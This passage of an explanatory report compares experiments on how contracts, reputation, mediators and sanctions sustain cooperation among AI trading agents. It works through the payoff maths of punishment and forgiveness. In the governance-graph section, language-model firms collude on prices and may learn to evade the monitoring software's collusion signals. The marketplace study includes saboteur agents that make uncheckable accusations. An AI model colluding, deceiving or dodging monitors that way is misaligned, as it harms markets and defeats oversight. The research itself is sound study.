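None of this shows how often an AI judge would be right when two trading agents each argue their own side. Wei and colleagues' chats would be a good place to start, because nearly all of them have a correct answer, except those in which Alice's manager cancels and no policy covers whether a manager may. A researcher could give a judge the transcript and let the assistant argue that Alice had released it from booking the room, varying which model writes the argument and whether the argument cites an expert. The judge could then order the assistant to book the room, and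 the researcher could see whether it does.

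## Comparing and combining the mechanisms

Most experiments with AI agents test a single remedy, and each uses its own models, games and payoffs, so their results are hard to compare. Two studies from 2026 tested several mechanisms side by side. Their findings on contracts conflict, and neither tested ways to help agents that could not keep their promises.

### Four mechanisms in the same games

Tewolde and colleagues had six models play four games against one another. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Three games were the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and a three-player public goods game. In the fourth, the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both sellers get that price. If they differ, the lower-priced seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the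 lower price minus 2. Each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, so selfish sellers both end up at 2.

The models played each game without any mechanism and also under each of these:

- *Repetition.* The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round after each one.
- *Reputation.* Players change partners every round but see what the new partner did recently. In a fuller version, they also see the records of the partner's earlier partners.
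- *Mediators.* Players propose rules for a mediator, vote on them and decide whether to delegate.
- *Contracts.* Players propose and vote on rules for payments, then decide whether to accept the winner.

The table shows average payoffs, on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Average |
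|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Mediators | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Contracts lead mostly because of their results in the public goods game. In the other three games they did about as well as mediators, and in the trust game repetition alone did better than both.

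In the trust game, though, a high score shows that investors invested but not that their partners repaid them. Once the investor has invested, the two payoffs add up to 20 whether the partner shares the returns or keeps them all.

The averages also don't show who gains from a contract, because payments between players cancel out. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude earned 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point everyone gets if nobody contributes. Qwen earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 everyone gets from full cooperation. Both figures varied a lot between repetitions, but an agent can lose by accepting generous terms while the group gains.

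Reputation did worst. When partners changed every round, the models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Against a partner that had just defected, they defected 80–100% of the time. A bare record cannot show whether a partner defected to cheat someone or to punish cheating. The fuller version of the record can help distinguish the two, but the models did even worse with it, perhaps because they use long histories badly.

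In theory, all four mechanisms can work. Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediators and contracts can each sustain, in equilibrium, any outcome that gives every player more than mutual defection does. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation can do the same if another round is likely enough. The proof for repetition relies on endless punishment, under which a defector in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 point and loses 4, as calculated earlier. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the theorem doesn't establish what agents will actually do.

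Part of the gap between mechanisms comes from weaker models such as GPT-4o, which often failed to use a good mediator. Tewolde and colleagues calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more. Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02, because the models that sometimes cooperated died out. With repetition the score rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediators or contracts it reached about 1. (The method does not work for reputation.)

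This calculation reuses the results of the original games and changes only how common each model is, so no model learns anything. It suggests that the choice between repetition, mediators and contracts matters most in a mixed population that includes some weak agents.

### Eight conditions in one marketplace

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, published by Ng and Shen in July 2026, makes its comparison in a setting closer to trade. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods but benefited only from the other two, so they had to barter. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 for each unit it consumed of a good it needed. An agent that received an offer could accept it, refuse it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. After 50 rounds, the researchers began adding saboteurs, simple programs that always cheated.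 There were 4 at first, then 8, and 16 for the last 50 of the 200 rounds.

In every condition, the agents could send messages and see how each partner had treated them before. The table gives the average points of the honest agents.

| Condition | What it added | First 50 rounds | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Software could carry out a trade for both sides | 359 | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Public ratings, and agents could drop partners and seek new ones | 339 | 1,352 |
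| Governance | Software warned, fined and suspended agents | 318 | 1,288 |
| Baseline | Nothing | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | A 6-point penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Public ratings | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | A victim could pay 1 point to file, and a guilty agent lost 5 | 206 | 852 |
| Sanctions | An agent could pay 1 point to take 3 from another | 189 | 685 |

Ng and Shen conclude that preventing breach works better than punishing it. Mediation ranked first, but the setup favored it. Using the mediator was free, while complaints and sanctions cost points. The agents' instructions also described delegation to the mediator as "your strongest tool against defection".

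The order of the conditions was almost the same before any saboteur arrived, so sanctions and complaints must have done badly for a reason other than sabotage. Ng and Shen suggest that agents left the punishing to others and that the filing fee discouraged complaints. But agents that never sanction or complain should do about as well as agents in the baseline, and agents in the sanction and complaint conditions did far worse. They may have punished each other enough to destroy a lot of value, or the risk of punishment may have put them off trading.

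Contracts led to only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the baseline. Each contract took several steps, and agents rejected or ignored about 30% of proposed contracts. Agents broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due. In a one-unit trade, an agent could gain at most about 3 points by keeping its goods, which is half the penalty, so some of these breaches may have resulted from mistakes or shortages. Ng and Shen do not sort them by cause. The fall in trade may matter less than it seems, since agents with contracts still earned 93% as much as agents in the baseline.

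The closest thing to a test of combined mechanisms is network rewiring, in which agents had public ratings and could also drop partners. They earned 22% more than agents with ratings alone, as the enforcement theory would predict.

Each condition ran only once, however, so chance may explain some of the differences. In a later set of runs with mediation, Ng and Shen replaced the simple saboteurs with language models instructed to do harm. The first version *raised* the honest agents' points by 14%. Ng and Shen think these clumsy saboteurs gave the honest agents more opportunities to trade, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain the increase. Mediation's lead over the second-placed condition was only slightly larger, at 15%. The most harmful saboteurs lowered the honest agents' points by 13%, largely by citing real trades and adding accusations about motives that nobody could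 check.

### What both comparisons leave out

Contracts ranked first in one study and fifth in the other, probably because the agents used them differently. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, one contract covered the whole game, and most of the models would have defected without it. In the marketplace, agents needed a new contract for each trade, and they already met the same partners repeatedly and could see their past behavior. Contracts had less to add there because the marketplace baseline already resembled Tewolde and colleagues' repetition mechanism.

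Neither study tested capacity building. No agent was given a missing tool, had a term clarified or was asked why it had failed. Such help would have made little difference, because the agents could usually carry out what they agreed to. Agents in both studies also had instructions to maximise their own points, and the marketplace instructions added that they had "no obligation to cooperate".

These choices favour the enforcement theory because they rule out almost every breach that isn't deliberate. The rankings are some evidence of which mechanisms restrain selfish agents that can keep their agreements. They could be quite different in a market where agents also forget orders and misread deadlines.

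### What accidents do to punishment

Permanent punishment does no harm if nobody makes mistakes, because nobody triggers it. Suppose, though, that two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and both mean to cooperate, but each fails by accident in 5% of rounds. The chance that neither fails in a given round is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so at least one fails in 9.75% of rounds. If any breach leads to permanent defection, cooperation ends after about ten rounds on average (1/0.0975).

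A shorter punishment wastes less. While cooperation lasts, each agent averages 1.95 points a round, which is 0.95 more than it gets from mutual defection. Suppose that a breach by either agent leads to k rounds of mutual defection, after which both cooperate again, and that each later round counts for 0.8 as much as the one before. The agreement is then worth V more to each agent than constant defection, where

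V = 0.95 + 0.8(1 − 0.0975(1 − 0.8ᵏ))V.

The second term is the value of carrying on, reduced by the 9.75% chance of a pause. An agent that breaks the agreement deliberately gains 0.95 points on average and makes the pause certain. The punishment deters if the loss from making the pause certain is larger than that gain.

| Punished rounds after any breach | Value of the agreement | Deters deliberate breach? |
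|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75 | No |
| 1 | 4.41 | No |
| 2 | 4.17 | Yes |
| 3 | 3.99 | Yes |
| Endless | 3.42 | Yes |

Selfish agents do best with the shortest punishment that still deters. When punishment lasts two rounds, they try to cooperate about 84% of the time in the long run. When it never ends, they eventually stop cooperating for good. Complete forgiveness works better than either, but only between agents that keep their word without the threat of punishment.

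### When to forgive and when to ask

An agent that sees a breach may not know the cause, but its partner's record can help identify it. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) derives a rule for how many defections to forgive by comparing a friendly partner, which defects only by accident, with a hostile one, which cooperates only by accident. With a 5% error rate, a hostile partner is 19 times as likely to defect as a friendly one (0.95/0.05), and a friendly partner is 19 times as likely to cooperate as a hostile one.

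Suppose an agent starts out 90% sure that its partner is friendly, which is odds of 9 to 1. A defection in the first round changes the odds to 9 to 19, so the agent should suspect its partner. If the same defection comes after three cooperative rounds, the odds are still more than 3,000 to 1 in the partner's favour. In general, if the starting belief is p and the error rate is ε, the agent should forgive k defections in h rounds as long as

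k < ½(h + ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln((1 − ε)/ε)).

With the numbers above, the agent would forgive five defections in ten rounds, which is far too generous towards a clever cheat. The rule assumes that a hostile partner defects nearly every time, so the agent would mistake one that defects every other round for a friendly partner with very bad luck.

Language models may punish defections even when they aren't strategic. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), models from OpenAI and Google played tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They became more forgiving when one of the other players moved at random. After an opponent had exploited it, OpenAI's model cooperated in the next round 23.4% of the time, up from 15.5%, and Google's did so 11.0% of the time, up from 3.4%. Both still punished most defections, although the random player's defections were not strategic.

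Asking about the cause can be better than guessing. Suppose an inquiry always recognises an accident, and the agents stop cooperating only after a deliberate breach. If each inquiry costs each agent c points, the agreement is worth

(0.95 − 0.0975c)/0.2 = 4.75 − 0.49c.

This is more than the 4.17 from two punished rounds as long as c is below about 1.2 points. An imperfect inquiry can also work. If it wrongly condemned 10% of accidents, cooperation would still last about 100 rounds on average instead of ten. It would need to catch only just over a quarter of deliberate breaches to deter them, because being caught ends an agreement worth more than 4 points.

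An inquiry isn't worth its cost when the cause of a breach is already fairly clear. Suppose that dropping an honest seller costs a buyer $2,000, keeping a cheat costs $5,000, and an inquiry that finds the true cause costs $300. If s is the share of breaches that are accidents, a buyer that drops every seller after a breach loses 2,000s on average, and a buyer that forgives every breach loses 5,000(1 − s). An inquiry is the cheapest option when s is between 15% and 94%. Above that range the buyer should forgive the breach, and below it the buyer should drop the seller. The policy also affects s, because a buyer known to forgive everything will attract cheats.

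Compensation can make the cause of a breach matter less. Under the earlier contract, where a lone defector pays its partner 2 points, an agent gains nothing by breaching deliberately, an accidental breach leaves the partner no worse off, and cooperation can resume at once. Two agents that make mistakes equally often will pay each other about the same amount over time, so the payments roughly cancel out, whereas mutual defection hurts both.

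In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015) use a mathematical model of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and find that agreements can survive frequent mistakes if agents give up some of their payoff when they apologise and the apology is sincere enough. Games run by Ufeoshi and colleagues showed that not every language model responds this way.

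### From questions to penalties

A marketplace can also use these responses in sequence. The European Union does this, starting with talks and ending with fines, and Tallberg found that the combination worked better than either part alone. After a first late delivery, the marketplace could ask the seller for an explanation. After a second, the seller would have to fix the cause, with help if needed. After a third within ten orders, the seller would lose its deposit.

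This order separates honest sellers from frequent cheats quite well. A seller that fails by accident on 5% of orders has a 40% chance of at least one late delivery in ten orders, but only a 1.2% chance of three or more. A seller that cheats on half its orders has a 95% chance of three or more. But a careful cheat could stop at two, and a large fraud needs only one breach. In the earlier example, a seller could gain $5,000 from its first sale and replace its ruined name for $900.

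The response therefore has to depend on how serious a breach is as well as how often the seller has failed before. Elinor Ostrom called this graduated sanctions and made it one of eight principles for managing shared resources in *Governing the Commons* (1990). *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) summarises the principle as saying that the severity of a sanction must depend on the seriousness of the violation. A marketplace that followed it could take a seller's whole deposit after a first fraud, but only ask the seller about a day's delay.

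Experiments with AI agents have barely tested this principle. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) compares groups in which one dominant agent could take as much of a shared resource as it liked with groups in which that agent had a fixed limit. When GPT-5 was the dominant agent, the resource collapsed within four rounds without the limit and lasted all twelve rounds with it. The paper treats the limit as similar to a graduated sanction, but the limit prevents overuse rather than punishing it, so the result is better evidence for commitment devices than for graduated sanctions.

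### Governance graphs

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a ladder of sanctions. The design, called a *governance graph*, is a public file that lists the states an agent can be in, such as "warned" or "fined", and what moves it from one to another.

Two language models each ran a firm in a simulated market with two goods. Every round, they decided how much of each good to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could not talk to each other, but they could collude by each leaving one good to the other, which kept prices high. Software monitored their output for signs of this and responded in steps.

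| State | Consequence | Way back to good standing |
|---|---|---|
| Warned | A public notice but no cost | The warning expires |
| Fined | 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and at least $200 | Two good rounds earn a credit that lowers the fine by one level |
| Suspended | No production for a fixed time, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |

For comparison, some firms had no rules against collusion, and others had only a written ban in their instructions. The researchers ran each condition 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and in pairs. They scored collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

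| Outcome | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban had no reliable effect, and with GPT-5 Mini the average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The governance graph lowered the score in all six pairings of models.

The threat of sanctions was not enough by itself. The software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, or nearly five fines per run, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or other sanction. It suspended firms only 12 times and refused 244 other suspensions because the signs of collusion had not lasted long enough. By contrast, Ostrom's human groups that talked and chose to have fines rarely needed them.

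Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues expect sanctions to deter collusion when the chance of sanctions times the expected loss from them is at least the extra profit from colluding, which is almost the same condition as for a marketplace's fine. A free warning adds nothing to that loss, so the later steps have to make up for it. They can do so only if the firm stays in the market long enough to reach them.

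It is hard to tell which part of the design produced the effect. The main comparison has no version with a single flat fine or without ways for firms to recover, so it cannot show that gradual sanctions are better than sudden ones. The notices also told firms how to recover, which may have helped independently of the fines. The software looked for concentrated and specialised production, the same two things the collusion score measured, so firms may have learned to avoid these signs of collusion while keeping some of its profits. The firms were also obeying a rule against cooperating with each other, and had made no promises.

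The marketplace study adapted this design for its governance condition, which raised honest agents' points by only 7% over the baseline. The adapted version also penalised agents that produced or traded too little, even if they could not find a partner.

A better experiment would add the parts one at a time. *AgentCity* (2026) plans something like this for agents that share resources and produce goods together. Each successive condition keeps the earlier Ostrom principles and adds more. This can show what monitoring adds to clear boundaries, for example, but not what monitoring would achieve without them. A design that also switched help and penalties on and off separately would test the two theories more directly.

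### How the penalty affects who pays for help

Better rules cannot help agents that lack the means to comply. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery and could propose rules, vote on them and have software carry them out. When there were enough fish for everyone, the share of groups that survived intact was 22.5 percentage points higher with these powers than without them. The advantage disappeared when the catch could not support all five agents.

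The form of the penalty affects who wants to supply the missing capacity. *Enforcement and capacity building in international cooperation* (Urpelainen, 2010) models a rich donor that gives a poor country aid in return for carrying out a policy. The country sometimes fails because it lacks capacity, and the donor cannot distinguish this from deliberate breach. If a failure leads both sides to suspend cooperation, the donor loses too, so both prefer to build the country's capacity. If the donor can demand compensation instead, it builds capacity only when cooperation would otherwise be impossible.

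Something similar could happen in the server sale. Suppose a buyer earns $200 a week from dealing with a seller whose agent misses three deadlines a year. Each missed deadline costs the buyer $100, and a scheduler that would prevent them all costs $600 a year. If the buyer suspends its orders for two weeks after each failure, it also loses $400 in earnings each time. Its losses then total $1,500 a year, and it would save $900 by paying for the scheduler. If the seller instead pays $100 in compensation for each failure, the buyer loses nothing and has no reason to pay for the scheduler. The seller has no reason to buy it either, since it pays only $300 a year in compensation.

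Compensation gives the better result because the missed deadlines together do $300 of damage, and preventing them would cost twice as much. The suspensions made the scheduler worth buying only by making each failure more expensive. If each missed deadline did $300 of damage, the seller would owe $900 a year and would buy the scheduler if it could afford to. The poor country in Urpelainen's model may not be able to afford the capacity it needs, in which case nobody builds it unless the donor has a reason to pay.
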